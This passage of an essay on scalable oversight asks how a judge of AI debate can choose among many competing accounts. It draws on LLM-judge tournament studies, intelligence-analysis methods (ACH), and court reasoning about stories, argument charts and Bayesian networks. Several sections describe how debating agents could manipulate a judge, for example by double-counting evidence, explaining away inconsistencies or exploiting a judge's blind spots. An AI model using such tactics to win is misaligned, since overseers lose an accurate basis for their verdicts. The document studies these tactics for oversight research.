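Scoring each account separately always produces a consistent ranking, apart from ties, but comparing accounts in pairs may not. Suppose the judge in the database case prefers the migration agent account to the intruder account, the intruder account to the script error account, and the script error account to the migration agent account. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking of the three accounts agrees with all three verdicts.

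In a knockout tournament of three accounts, one sits out the first match and then meets the winner. The verdict depends entirely on which one that is:

| First match | Winner | Sits out first match | Wins the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration agent v. intruder | Migration agent | Script error | Script error |
| Intruder v. script error | Intruder | Migration agent | Migration agent |
| Script error v. migration agent | Script error | Intruder | Intruder |

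Whoever arranges the draw can therefore choose the verdict. The tournament also hides the cycle, because it ends after two comparisons and the judge never makes the third. Comparing all three pairs would give each account one win, which would at least expose the contradiction.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted cycles in the verdicts of three small open models, which compared households in need of housing and patients in an emergency department. If a judge compares every pair of *n* items and item *i* wins *s*ᵢ comparisons, the number of cycles of three is

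C(n, 3) − Σ C(sᵢ, 2)

where C(*n*, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from *n*. In the database example this is 1 − 0 = 1. A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples.

Pokharel and colleagues found that cycles made up a roughly constant share of all triples as the list grew. If the judges had erred mostly on close calls, we would expect the share to fall, because a long list contains many triples whose members are far apart and easy to rank. The constant share suggests that these judges also contradicted themselves on cases that weren't close. At a constant share of 10%, for example, a judge would produce an average of one cycle among five accounts and 114 among 20.

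Stronger judges produce few cycles. Guan and Du found that the preferences of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were consistent in 89% to 98% of triples. But a perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer account would never produce a cycle.

### Tournaments that compare one aspect at a time

Guan and Du's aspect-wise tournaments, mentioned earlier for their handling of order, are the most fully tested way of choosing among many candidates in pairs. They work as follows:

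1. A model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the organizers pair them off.
2. Five judges, all instances of one weaker model, compare the two solutions in each pair. Each judge considers a single aspect, such as logical soundness or calculation errors, and may express no preference.
3. The solution with more votes advances, and chance decides ties.
4. The winners meet in further rounds until one solution is left.

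In one example, the problem was to count the ways to arrange seven numbers in a circle under certain rules. One solution gave the correct answer, 56, and the other gave 8 because it didn't multiply by the seven possible positions. Four of the five judges preferred the correct solution, and the judge checking units had no preference.

The table shows how often each method picked a correct solution from the eight that GPT-5.2 wrote. GPT-5-mini was the judge in every row except the first.

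| Method | AIME (competition mathematics) | HMMT (harder competition mathematics) | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no judge | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Knockout, one general verdict per match | 66.7% | 28.0% | 10.3% | 59.3% |
| Knockout, five general verdicts per match | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Each solution alone, aspect by aspect | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
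| Knockout, aspect by aspect | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

Dividing the question into aspects seems to have mattered more than comparing solutions in pairs. Judges who approved or rejected each solution on its own, one aspect at a time, did better on all four tasks than a general judge comparing solutions in a knockout. The judge was also a weaker model than the one that wrote the solutions, which is encouraging for scalable oversight.

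Accuracy rose with 16 candidate solutions instead of eight, from 82.7% to 85.3% on AIME, from 39.8% to 41.9% on HMMT, from 15.0% to 15.3% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 70.0% to 72.3% on chess moves. This doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues' result, because they added only wrong options to a list that already contained the right one. An extra solution from GPT-5.2 might be right when all the others are wrong, just as a fifth agent in the database case might be the first to name the true cause.

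On Humanity's Last Exam, all 16 solutions were wrong for 72% of the questions, so the tournament had to pick a wrong one. When at least one solution was right, the tournament picked a right one 97% of the time on HMMT, 89% on chess moves and only 55% on Humanity's Last Exam. Selection was least reliable on these expert questions, which GPT-5.2 usually got wrong.

The draw made little difference, with accuracy on AIME ranging from 80.7% to 84.0% over five random draws. Guan and Du attribute this to most problems having several correct solutions, so another can still win if one is eliminated early. If only one account is true, no other true account can win in its place. On the chess task, comparing all 28 pairs raised accuracy from 70.0% to 75.7%, where the highest possible accuracy was 80%.

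### Why more judges add so little

Five general verdicts per match improved on one by only about one to three points. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, give a formula that helps explain this. If a panel has K judges, each wrong with probability e, and the average correlation between their errors is r, the variance of the share of judges who are wrong is

(1/K) e(1 − e) [1 + (K − 1)r]

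Suppose each judge is wrong 20% of the time. For a single judge, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With five judges and r = 0, it falls to 0.032, a fifth as much. With five judges and r = 0.8, it falls only to 0.134, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.128. This is equivalent to Kohli's formula for effective votes, because the variance equals a single judge's variance divided by the number of effective votes, which is about 1.2 for five judges with r = 0.8.

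The panel's error rate depends on how the judges' errors coincide, as well as on the variance. If the five judges are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. If they all give the same verdict in 80% of cases and judge independently in the rest, which also makes r = 0.8, the majority is wrong 17% of the time, only slightly less often than a single judge.

Laddha and colleagues found almost no benefit from panels. They tested 16 small models on judging whether answers were correct, then formed every panel of three from the best five. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. Letting judges discuss their verdicts lowered accuracy in every arrangement the researchers tried. These judges were given the correct answer and only had to compare, so they may make different kinds of errors from a debate judge. Guan and Du's results suggest that giving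 judges different aspects to examine is more useful than asking them all the same question.

### What argument might change

The candidates in these experiments didn't respond to one another. An opponent could help the judge by pointing out differences that GPT-5's scores didn't reflect, or by quoting evidence the judge hadn't seen. Elasky and colleagues support this with their finding that a single criticism often helps a weak judge.

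Argument can also lead a judge away from the right answer. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, very weak judges did worse when two advisers debated than when the advisers didn't interact. This is the closest available comparison between silent and arguing candidates, but it involved only two advisers. Debaters may also target a judge's blind spots, which a model that is only trying to solve a problem has no reason to do.

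Debate also makes it harder to correct for the effect of order on the verdict. When candidates don't debate, the organizers only need to shuffle them and have the judge read them again. But a transcript in which 20 agents answer one another makes no sense in a different order, so the organizers would have to rerun the whole debate to find out whether speaking first or last had decided the verdict.

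## Intelligence practice: the table of competing hypotheses and its tests

Intelligence analysts had to choose among many incompatible accounts long before anyone proposed AI debate. Their best-known method for doing so is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

According to the book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, analysts often pick the answer they suspect is right, look for evidence that supports it, and stop once they have enough. They don't notice that most of this evidence fits other answers just as well. Comparing all the answers at once would avoid this mistake, but few people can keep five or seven hypotheses in mind while working out how each piece of evidence bears on each one. Heuer's solution is to write the hypotheses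 and evidence in a table.

### The eight steps

1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from people who have different perspectives.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. This includes the analysts' own assumptions, and anything they would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or not applicable.
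4. Delete evidence that doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider whether to add, reword or combine any hypotheses.
5. Work down each column, trying to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that might be wrong, misleading or open to another interpretation.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
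8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer illustrates steps 3 and 4 with a patient's high temperature, which shows that the patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. In an invented table on whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, Saddam Hussein's public statement is consistent with every hypothesis, because he might have said the same whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be more useful evidence, since they would be more likely if Iraq were preparing to retaliate.

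The rule in step 5 exists because analysts can compile a long list of consistent evidence for almost any reasonable hypothesis, while a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject one. But Heuer calls the resulting order "only a rough ranking," because some evidence matters more than the rest, and insists that the analyst should make the decision rather than simply follow the table's ranking.

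He also separates disproved hypotheses from unproven ones. An analyst shouldn't dismiss the possibility of deception for lack of evidence, because a competent deceiver leaves little. Likewise, finding no signs of a login doesn't rule out an intruder, who may have erased them.

Heuer doesn't prescribe a number of hypotheses, but warns that more than seven may be unmanageable and suggests grouping them for a first pass. A judge with 20 accounts would have to group them, and could lose information by doing so. Suppose the judge in the database case combines the script error and the migration agent's mistake into one hypothesis, "internal mistake," and treats the two as equally likely beforehand. The delete command under the migration agent's credentials has a probability of 0.1 after a script error and 0.9 after a mistake by the migration agent, so it has a probability of 0.5 under the combined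 hypothesis. The judge would mark the command as consistent with "internal mistake," and the table would no longer show that it is evidence against the script error.

### The database case as a table

The next table uses the likelihoods the judge assigned earlier. It marks an item as inconsistent (I) with an account if the item's likelihood under that account is 0.2 or less, and as consistent (C) otherwise.

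| Evidence | Script error | Migration agent | Intruder | Disk failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: delete command under the migration agent's credentials | I | C | C | I |
| E2: no unfamiliar login | C | C | I | C |
| E3: muted alert | I | I | C | I |
| E4: healthy disks | C | C | C | I |
| Inconsistencies | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Counting inconsistencies ranks the disk failure last and the script error next to last, as Bayes' rule did. But it ties the migration agent with the intruder, whereas Bayes' rule made the migration agent 1.7 times as probable. That difference comes entirely from cells marked as consistent, which the count ignores. Each leading account has one inconsistent item with a likelihood of 0.2, and these cancel out. The migration agent leads because its account makes E1 and E2 very likely (0.9 each), while the intruder account makes E1 and E3 somewhat less likely (0.6 and 0.8).

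Small changes near the threshold can also decide the verdict. If the judge raised the likelihood of E2 given an intruder from 0.2 to 0.21, the intruder account would have no inconsistencies and would win, even though the migration agent account would still be 1.6 times as probable.

A more serious weakness is that agents can remove inconsistencies by adding detail. When the agent blaming an intruder added that the intruder had stolen the migration agent's password, the likelihood of E2 rose to 0.7. The detailed account then had no inconsistencies and won the count, even though its posterior was only about 18%. The count ignores priors, so it would be the same whether intruders caused half of all such losses or one in a thousand.

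The judge can't score "none of these" sensibly either. With the likelihoods made up for it earlier, "none of these" would have one inconsistency and tie with the two leaders, despite a posterior of 12%. Without such numbers, the judge couldn't mark any evidence as inconsistent with it, because an unspecified cause doesn't make any particular evidence unlikely. No other hypothesis could then rank above it.

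Deleting undiagnostic evidence can make this worse. Suppose someone finds the badge record of the employee who knew the password. The judge would mark it as inconsistent with all four accounts. If the judge then deletes every row whose marks are all the same, the table loses the best evidence that all four accounts are false. The judge would catch this by also following the advice in Heuer's fourth step to ask whether the table needs another hypothesis.

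Most of these problems come from the shorthand of Cs and Is. Heuer allows analysts to instead write in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. That turns the table into the table of likelihoods from the Bayesian calculation, and a judge who adds priors can compute the posteriors.

Even the shorthand table requires an entry for every account on every item. In an open debate, the agent blaming an intruder could talk at length about the muted alert and hope that nobody mentions the missing login, but in the table that omission would leave an empty cell. The table also shows that the two leading accounts differ only on E2 and E3, so the judge knows what to ask about next. Step 6 adds a useful question about both items: could whoever deleted the data also have edited the log? If so, the missing login is much weaker evidence against an intruder.

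### Tests with analysts and students

Most controlled tests of ACH have been disappointing, though Heuer called the method "surprisingly effective." In one of the most relevant, a randomized trial by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), half of the 50 intelligence analysts learned ACH and used it, while the other half worked however they liked. All of them used 12 pieces of evidence to judge four hypotheses, the same number as there are accounts in the database case. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) summarize the trial's results in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*.

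The analysts who used ACH were no more accurate, and possibly less so, and their probabilities were less coherent. Coherence requires, for example, that the probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses add up to 100% if the list is complete. Most analysts in the ACH group also ignored the rule to count only inconsistent evidence and considered consistent evidence too. In the other group, 80% drew a similar table without being told to. The trial is therefore a better test of Heuer's detailed instructions than of whether using a table helps.

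Dhami and colleagues then tested the layout of the table. They gave 161 university staff and students 12 pieces of evidence, already marked for consistency with two hypotheses, A and B. They chose the marks so that people who relied only on consistent evidence would pick A, while people who relied on inconsistent evidence, or balanced both, would pick B.

| Layout | Picked A (relied only on consistent evidence) |
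|---|---|
| Hypotheses across the top, as in ACH | 62% |
| Hypotheses down the side | 39% |
| Paragraphs of text | 67% |

Heuer's layout was not much better than ordinary text, but swapping the table's rows and columns helped considerably. Dhami and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to consider one hypothesis at a time and to read across than down. This goes against Heuer's third step, in which analysts take one piece of evidence at a time and compare all the hypotheses against it. The layout did not affect whether people took account of how credible the evidence was.

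In a second study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked on similar problems presented in Heuer's layout, without any training in ACH. Two thirds balanced consistent and inconsistent evidence, 19% relied only on consistent evidence and 15% only on inconsistent evidence. Most therefore didn't have the bias that ACH is supposed to correct.

Dhami and colleagues also altered the credibility of the evidence so that a different hypothesis became the better supported one. Among participants who balanced consistent and inconsistent evidence, 98% changed their answer to match, compared with 73% of those who relied on consistent evidence and 33% of those who relied on inconsistent evidence. People in the last group did what ACH recommends and changed their answers least often, but there were only nine of them.

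In Maegherman, Ask and colleagues' *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, 191 law students investigated a criminal case after learning about either ACH or bias in general. Both groups favored questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no bias toward guilt for ACH to reduce. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the table. The study is weak evidence against the method, but it suggests that explaining the table to people doesn't ensure they will use it.

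### Experts who work for one side

AI debaters don't start out neutral, so an experiment with partisan experts is especially relevant. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students, who all knew how to assess whether testimony is credible, to act as expert witnesses. Participants first learned by letter and phone call that they had been hired by the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. They then all read the same ambiguous case file about an allegation of child sexual abuse.

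About half the participants used ACH to compare three hypotheses: that the allegation was true, that it was deliberately false, or that other people's suggestions had influenced it. They chose the evidence themselves, marked each item against each hypothesis, deleted items that had the same mark for all three, and looked for the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies. The other participants followed the usual German procedure, which also requires experts to consider alternative hypotheses and try to rule them out, but doesn't use a table.

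Otzipka and Volbert measured how credible participants found the allegation, from 0 to 100, and which evidence they found most compelling. An evidence score of +1 means all the evidence a participant picked supported the allegation, and −1 means all of it counted against the allegation.

| Hired by | Credibility, usual procedure | Credibility, ACH | Evidence score, usual procedure | Evidence score, ACH |
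|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged victim's lawyer | 27.6 | 26.8 | −0.66 | −0.71 |
| Court | 24.2 | 31.6 | −0.72 | −0.78 |
| Defense | 21.5 | 19.0 | −0.80 | −0.94 |

ACH had no significant effect on either measure. The experts' employers did affect which evidence they chose. Experts hired by the defense picked more evidence against the allegation than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer. The difference was modest and only just statistically significant. ACH didn't reduce this difference, which was if anything slightly wider in the ACH group. Of the 31 experts who worked for the defense and used ACH, 26 picked only evidence that favored the defense.

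The experiment can't show whether ACH made anyone more accurate, because the case had no right answer. Otzipka and Volbert had also planned for at least 206 participants, and with only 159 they could easily have missed a small benefit. But a method meant to counteract partisanship ought to have a noticeable effect, and there was no sign of one. This may be partly because the experts chose which evidence to enter, so their partisanship could shape the table before they marked any cells.

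The earlier studies reviewed by Otzipka and Volbert, many of them small, had mixed results. In some, ACH reduced bias among people without professional experience or helped participants judge which evidence was diagnostic. Others found no benefit for bias, accuracy or the search for evidence. Some participants counted the same evidence twice. Others showed pseudo-diagnosticity, treating evidence as informative because it fit one hypothesis without checking how well it fit the others. People can make this mistake even though the table has a cell for every hypothesis, because they can fill in a row without comparing its cells.

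### Correcting and pooling probabilities

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami had more success with statistical methods applied to the analysts' probabilities afterward. One method corrected each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, and another combined the probabilities of several analysts. Both improved accuracy, and they worked best together.

Suppose a judge gives the migration agent 70%, the intruder 50%, the script error 20%, and the disk failure and "none of these" 10% each. The total is 160%, so at least one figure must be wrong. The simplest correction divides each figure by 1.6, which gives 44%, 31%, 13%, 6% and 6%. This makes the figures consistent, but it can't show which account the judge overrated. The correction probably matters more with many accounts, because people tend to give a longer list a higher total. Even with two hypotheses, 68% of the Dutch analysts and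 cadets gave probabilities that typically added up to more than 100%.

But if a judge leaves "none of these" off the list, the correction makes the probabilities of the listed accounts add up to 100%, even when the judge suspects that all of those accounts are false.

Pooling probably transfers less well to AI judges, because it works when different judges' errors partly cancel out, and AI models often make the same errors. A developer could still correct each AI judge's probabilities before averaging them, since the correction takes almost no computation.

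### The case for ACH

Defenders of ACH can fairly object that the trials don't test it well. Each half of the 50-analyst trial had only 25 people, and most participants in these experiments were new to the method. Otzipka and Volbert gave their participants step-by-step instructions but no training beforehand, although they cite a pilot study in which a practice case with feedback made no difference. The control groups often did something similar to ACH anyway.

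The experiments also left out much of the procedure. Otzipka and Volbert supplied the hypotheses and guided participants only through steps 2 to 5, so nobody had to think of a missing one, though the chapter says that an analyst who doesn't think of the right hypothesis will "obviously" not get the right answer. The trials with analysts and experts also used just two to four hypotheses. The table might be more useful with seven, when it is harder to remember how each piece of evidence bears on each hypothesis.

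Another defense of ACH is that its main benefit is transparency. Houck's *Thinking in Columns, Not Tunnels* recommends the method to forensic scientists as one of several techniques that make reasoning explicit and open to challenge. Heuer likewise describes the finished table as an audit trail. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can find the cell responsible and dispute it, which is difficult with a page of prose.

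This is a good reason to keep the table, but it differs from Heuer's original claim that the method helps analysts avoid mistakes. Transparency makes verdicts more accurate only if someone finds an error in the table and corrects it. In the experiments, participants worked alone and nobody challenged their tables. Debate would supply challengers, so the table might be more useful there than it is to a lone analyst.

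*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in *Studies in Intelligence*, criticizes the theory behind the method, objecting that Heuer's book offers psychological "tricks" without explaining what justifies a conclusion. That criticism is fair for the rule about counting inconsistencies. A single item of evidence can refute a hypothesis that makes it impossible, but if the hypothesis only makes the item unlikely, the judge also has to consider how unlikely the item is under the other hypotheses.

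### Language models and the table

Language models have used ACH, but nobody seems to have measured whether it makes their verdicts more accurate. The closest test is of an earlier step, proposing hypotheses. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the facts of 988 cases with the conclusions removed. The cases included accidents, company finances and computer system failures. Each model proposed explanations or predictions twice, once directly and once with access to 12 techniques from intelligence analysis and similar fields, including ACH. Another model then compared the results in pairs.

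The techniques improved the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model without them, gained the most, and its share of comparisons won rose from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost the most, dropping from 72% to 57%. On failures of computer systems, the category most like the database case, ten of the 15 models improved, most only slightly.

Zhong and colleagues noticed that some models used the techniques to work out several plausible explanations, then left many of them out of the final answer. That would be a serious mistake for a judge of many accounts, because one of the omitted explanations could be true. The models chose which techniques to use, so the results don't isolate the effect of ACH. The results also measure how another model rated a set of hypotheses, not whether a judge would pick the right one.

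*GroundWork* (2026) describes another system, in which a language model fills in a table much like Heuer's. In one example, an analyst wrote two opposing five-year forecasts about whether the United States and its allies can reduce their dependence on China for magnets. The model retrieved evidence and marked how each piece bore on both forecasts. The table showed that the evidence favored neither forecast, because much of it described problems that both took for granted. A judge could easily have mistaken that evidence for support if each side had presented it separately. But a demonstration with two forecasts doesn't establish how often the model marks the cells correctly.

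Weaker models may have trouble keeping such records. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents record each hypothesis and attach evidence to it until they can support or refute it. In three runs of one task, GPT-5.5 reached a verdict on every hypothesis, while GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% open. In one run, GPT-4.1 ran computations but never attached the results to a hypothesis, then abandoned all three of its hypotheses. The judge in AI debate is often the weaker model, so it may be safer for the debaters to maintain the table and for the judge to rule on disputed cells.

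### Debaters who fill in the cells

A table of hypotheses and evidence resembles a debate in some ways. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) treats each cell marked inconsistent as an attack by a piece of evidence on a hypothesis. In AI debate, each agent could fill in the column for its own account, and the other agents could challenge its entries. With 20 accounts and 12 pieces of evidence, the table would have 240 cells, but the judge would need to examine only those in dispute.

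The table would also let the organizers check whether order had affected the verdict, by shuffling the rows and columns and asking the judge again. They can't do this with the transcript of a long debate, which makes no sense in a different order. Given Dhami and colleagues' results, they could also put the accounts down the side instead of across the top.

A debate could also require agents to list evidence against their own accounts. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents that diagnose faults in heavy-vehicle software. For each cause it proposes, an agent must give at least one piece of counter-evidence or state that it found none. In a debate, rivals who knew of counter-evidence could easily challenge an agent that claimed to have found none. The paper's system also treats agreement between agents that used different techniques as corroboration,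 which is riskier because models can share errors even when they work separately.

However, the agents would have a stake in every entry. The agent blaming the script could mark the delete command as consistent by saying that the script ran under the migration agent's credentials. Agents can explain away almost any inconsistency in this way, so the judge should ask for a probability and the reasons for it. The other agents could object if the figure were too high. But if the account were already unlikely, each would gain little from objecting, just as it would from refuting a weak rival in an open debate.

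Letting agents choose the evidence may be the bigger problem, especially if the judge counts inconsistencies. Suppose the agent blaming an intruder enters the muted alert as three pieces of evidence: someone muted the alert, no warning reached the engineer on duty, and the monitoring system recorded no alarm. The migration agent account now has three inconsistencies and the intruder account still has one, so the intruder account clearly wins what had been a tie. But the second and third items add no real information, because muting the alert would lead to both, whoever did it. A judge who used probabilities could correct for this by asking how likely each of them was once the alert had been muted. Both would be close to 100% likely under every account, so the extra rows would make almost no difference. Agents rewarded for winning have a reason to make a judge count evidence twice, which human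 analysts sometimes do by accident.

With more agents, the leading account could accumulate inconsistencies quickly. If four rivals each added two rows that counted against it, it would have eight more inconsistencies, and only one agent would have a reason to contest them. The judge could limit how many rows each agent adds or combine rows that describe the same event.

Neither rule would help with evidence that no agent wants to enter, such as the badge record. Someone with no account to defend would have to search for it, starting by asking, as Heuer does, what other evidence should exist if each account were true.

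## Court practice: stories, argument charts and the option of finding nothing proved

A court hears evidence from opposing sides, as a judge of AI debate does, and can end a case by finding that nobody has proved anything. Court practice is therefore relevant to two problems that the intelligence table does not solve: how to test accounts from sides that want to win, and what to do when no account is good enough.

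### How jurors settle on a story

Jurors hear evidence in a jumble. One witness may describe the wound, and the next may discuss the defendant's debts. According to the story model, which the psychologists Hastie and Pennington developed in the 1980s, jurors turn the evidence into a story about what happened, then base their verdict on that story instead of the evidence itself.

In Hastie and Pennington's experiments, mock jurors reached different verdicts on the same evidence depending on how easily they could make a story out of it. Evidence presented in the order of events made this easier. Jurors remembered the evidence equally well either way, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. An AI agent that tells its account in the order of events could gain the same advantage over a rival that answers point by point.

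People's reasoning also depended on when they were asked for a judgment. Those who gave a single judgment at the end reasoned as the story model predicts, while those who gave one after each block of evidence behaved more as if they were keeping a running total. Asking a human judge for a probability after every turn of a debate may therefore change how the judge reasons.

Jurors' confidence in a story depends on what The Open University's *Jury decision making* calls "certainty principles." Three of them matter here:

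- Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for.
- Coherence is whether the story is consistent, plausible and complete.
- Uniqueness is whether it is the only coherent story.

Uniqueness matters most when a judge must weigh many accounts. If several stories are coherent, jurors should be less sure of each. An ideal judge would be less sure too, since at most one of several incompatible accounts can have a probability above one half. But Windschitl and Wells's raffle experiment suggests that people may not follow this principle reliably.

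A judge can also apply uniqueness too widely. If two agents both blame an intruder but disagree about how the intruder got in, their disagreement is no reason to doubt that there was one.

A juror may prefer a story that neither side told. In the database case, a judge might think of the employee with the password without any agent's help. But a judge who knows less than the agents will often be unable to come up with such an explanation.

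### Charting each step

A good story can hide a weak inference. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore devised a chart to expose such weaknesses, as Prakken, Bex and Mackor (2020), in *Editors' Review and Introduction*, explain. The chart shows every step from a piece of evidence to the final conclusion. For the delete command in the database case, the steps might be:

1. The log has a delete command under the migration agent's credentials.
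2. Logs are usually accurate, so someone or something used those credentials to delete the data.
3. Usually only the migration agent uses its credentials, so the migration agent deleted the data.
4. Nobody had told it to delete anything, so it made a mistake.

Steps 2 and 3 each rely on a generalization that may have exceptions. In *An Argumentation-Based Analysis of the Simonshaven Case*, Prakken (2020) distinguishes three ways to attack such an argument. An opponent can deny a premise ("someone edited the log"), offer an exception to a generalization ("someone had stolen the password"), or argue for a contrary conclusion ("the script deleted the data").

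The distinction helps a judge see how much an attack achieves. Evidence of a stolen password breaks step 3, but it doesn't establish that an intruder deleted the data, because an employee might have stolen the password.

The main drawback of the charts is that they give no overview of a case. A judge with 20 accounts could check hundreds of steps and still not know which account made the most sense as a whole.

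### Testing stories in a real case

Prakken and colleagues had researchers analyze the same Dutch case to compare methods, and the journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published the results together in 2020. A woman had died violently while walking with her husband near Simonshaven. The couple had marital problems and lived apart. The husband said a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious, and that he woke to find his wife dead. A court convicted him of manslaughter.

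Evidence then emerged that another man had killed three women in the same area. He owned a map with crosses near the murder scenes, and an accomplice said that he hid in pits. Investigators found some of these pits at the marked places but nothing to connect him with this death, and the appeal court convicted the husband again.

van Koppen and Mackor (2020), in *A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case*, use a method called anchored narratives. The judge compares at least two stories and keeps asking why anyone should believe each part, until the answers rest on something generally accepted. A story has to be consistent in itself, fit the established facts of the case and fit what people know about the world. The husband's story did badly on general knowledge at first. Partners or former partners commit 52% of killings of women in the Netherlands, while strangers who leap from bushes to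 kill without robbery or rape are very rare. The evidence about the other man made the story less far-fetched.

Which evidence is useful depends on the rival story, as with the healthy disks in the database case. The wife's blood on the husband's clothes doesn't help decide whether he or a man in the bushes killed her, because he was beside her in both stories. It might help if he had claimed that a falling branch killed her.

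van Koppen and Mackor also look for gaps. The prosecution said that the husband drove to a pumping station to get rid of his gun, and witnesses had seen a dark car there. The husband's story didn't cover that period, so the sighting couldn't contradict it. A vague account can survive in this way because it predicts so little. In AI debate, the judge could require every agent to answer the same questions, such as who muted the alert and why.

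The hybrid theory combines this approach with charts. In *A hybrid formal theory of arguments, stories and criminal evidence*, Bex, van Koppen and colleagues (2010) use stories to explain what happened and arguments from the evidence to support or attack parts of each story. The judge keeps the overview and can also examine a doubtful step. Bex (2020), in *The Hybrid Theory of Stories and Arguments Applied to the Simonshaven Case*, used three stories and more than 50 arguments. The story in which the husband was guilty came out best, partly because he left some questions about his own story unanswered.

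### When every account attacks every other

With many arguments attacking one another, it can be hard to see which ones survive. Abstract argumentation, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, settles this by ignoring the content of the arguments and considering only which ones defeat which. Prakken uses two rules:

- An argument is "in" if every argument that defeats it is out.
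- An argument is "out" if an argument that is in defeats it.

The most cautious way to decide which arguments to accept gives what logicians call the grounded solution. It starts by accepting every argument that nothing defeats. It then rejects whatever the accepted arguments defeat, accepts any argument whose defeaters have all been rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Any remaining arguments stay undecided.

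Suppose *n* incompatible accounts, A₁ to Aₙ, each defeat all the others. Every account has a defeater, so the procedure cannot start and the grounded solution accepts none of them. A bolder judge could accept any one account and reject the rest without breaking either rule, but would have no reason to prefer one of these *n* choices. Prakken would call each account "defensible," because it is accepted under some of these choices, but not "justified," because it isn't accepted under all of them.

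Now suppose there is unanswered evidence against every account except A₁. The grounded solution changes in three steps:

1. Nothing defeats the evidence, so it is in.
2. The evidence defeats A₂ to Aₙ, so they are out.
3. Every account that defeated A₁ is out, so A₁ is in.

The evidence has to defeat every rival. If A₂ also survives, A₁ and A₂ still defeat each other, and both stay undecided. In the database case, only the healthy disks come close to refuting an account outright, so the other three accounts would stay undecided.

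A₁ can win in this way with no evidence in its favor. The result changes if the judge adds a "none of these" hypothesis that defeats, and is defeated by, every account. After A₂ to Aₙ are ruled out, A₁ and "none of these" still defeat each other, so the judge accepts neither. Prakken's approach tends to leave such a hypothesis off the chart because it admits exceptions only when there is evidence for them. This excludes conspiracy theories, but also any true cause that nobody has investigated.

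Prakken's framework also lets the judge prefer some arguments to others, and an argument for a contrary conclusion can't defeat one that the judge prefers. This helps when accounts are unequal, but a small preference can decide the outcome. Suppose one of 20 accounts has a probability of 8% and the other 19 have slightly under 5% each. If the judge prefers the leading account to each rival, nothing defeats it and it is accepted, although it is 92% likely to be false.

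In the Simonshaven case, Prakken found the argument for guilt defensible but not justified, so a conviction wasn't warranted. Any of four sets of preferences would have reversed this result. They concerned whether the other man was a plausible attacker, whether the police had looked properly for traces of someone else, and whether the husband's behavior afterward made sense if he was innocent. Prakken could identify these questions through the analysis but couldn't use it to answer them.

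### Networks of dependent evidence

A Bayesian network can represent degrees of uncertainty and overlapping evidence, which arguments handle poorly. It links each hypothesis and item of evidence to whatever directly influences it. In the database case, arrows from a stolen password to both the delete command and the missing login would keep the judge from treating the two as independent.

In *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks*, Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018) also give each source of evidence its own credibility. In their model, a statement from a credible witness favors its truth by 99 to 1, while a statement from a witness who isn't credible favors neither side. If a witness who isn't credible is equally likely to say yes or no, a statement is worth about 16 to 1 when the judge is 90% sure the witness is credible, and only about 3 to 1 when the judge is 50% sure.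 Even a little doubt about an AI agent's honesty should therefore greatly weaken evidence that rests only on that agent's word.

The next table shows how the probability that the husband was guilty changed as Fenton and colleagues added evidence.

| Evidence added | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Motive and physical capability | 21% |
| Testimony that he owned that type of gun, and a car seen at the pumping station | 53% |
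| Forensic evidence about the gun | 93% |
| A witness who contradicted him about the walk | 96% |
| Poor police work at the scene | 80% |
| Evidence about the other man | 46% |
| The other man's failure to match the husband's description | 74% |

They take 95% as the threshold for conviction. A court that stopped after the prosecution's evidence would have convicted the husband, while one that heard everything would not have. Similarly, a judge of AI debate who settled on the first account before hearing the others could reach a different verdict from one who heard them all.

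Fenton and colleagues chose most of the numbers by judgment. They tested the result by changing each of the network's 99 probabilities separately, and only seven could raise the probability of guilt above 95%. This is reassuring, although changing several together might have a larger effect. The number of people in the woods also mattered a good deal. With only ten, the probability of guilt would be just over 95%.

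### What the six analyses agreed on

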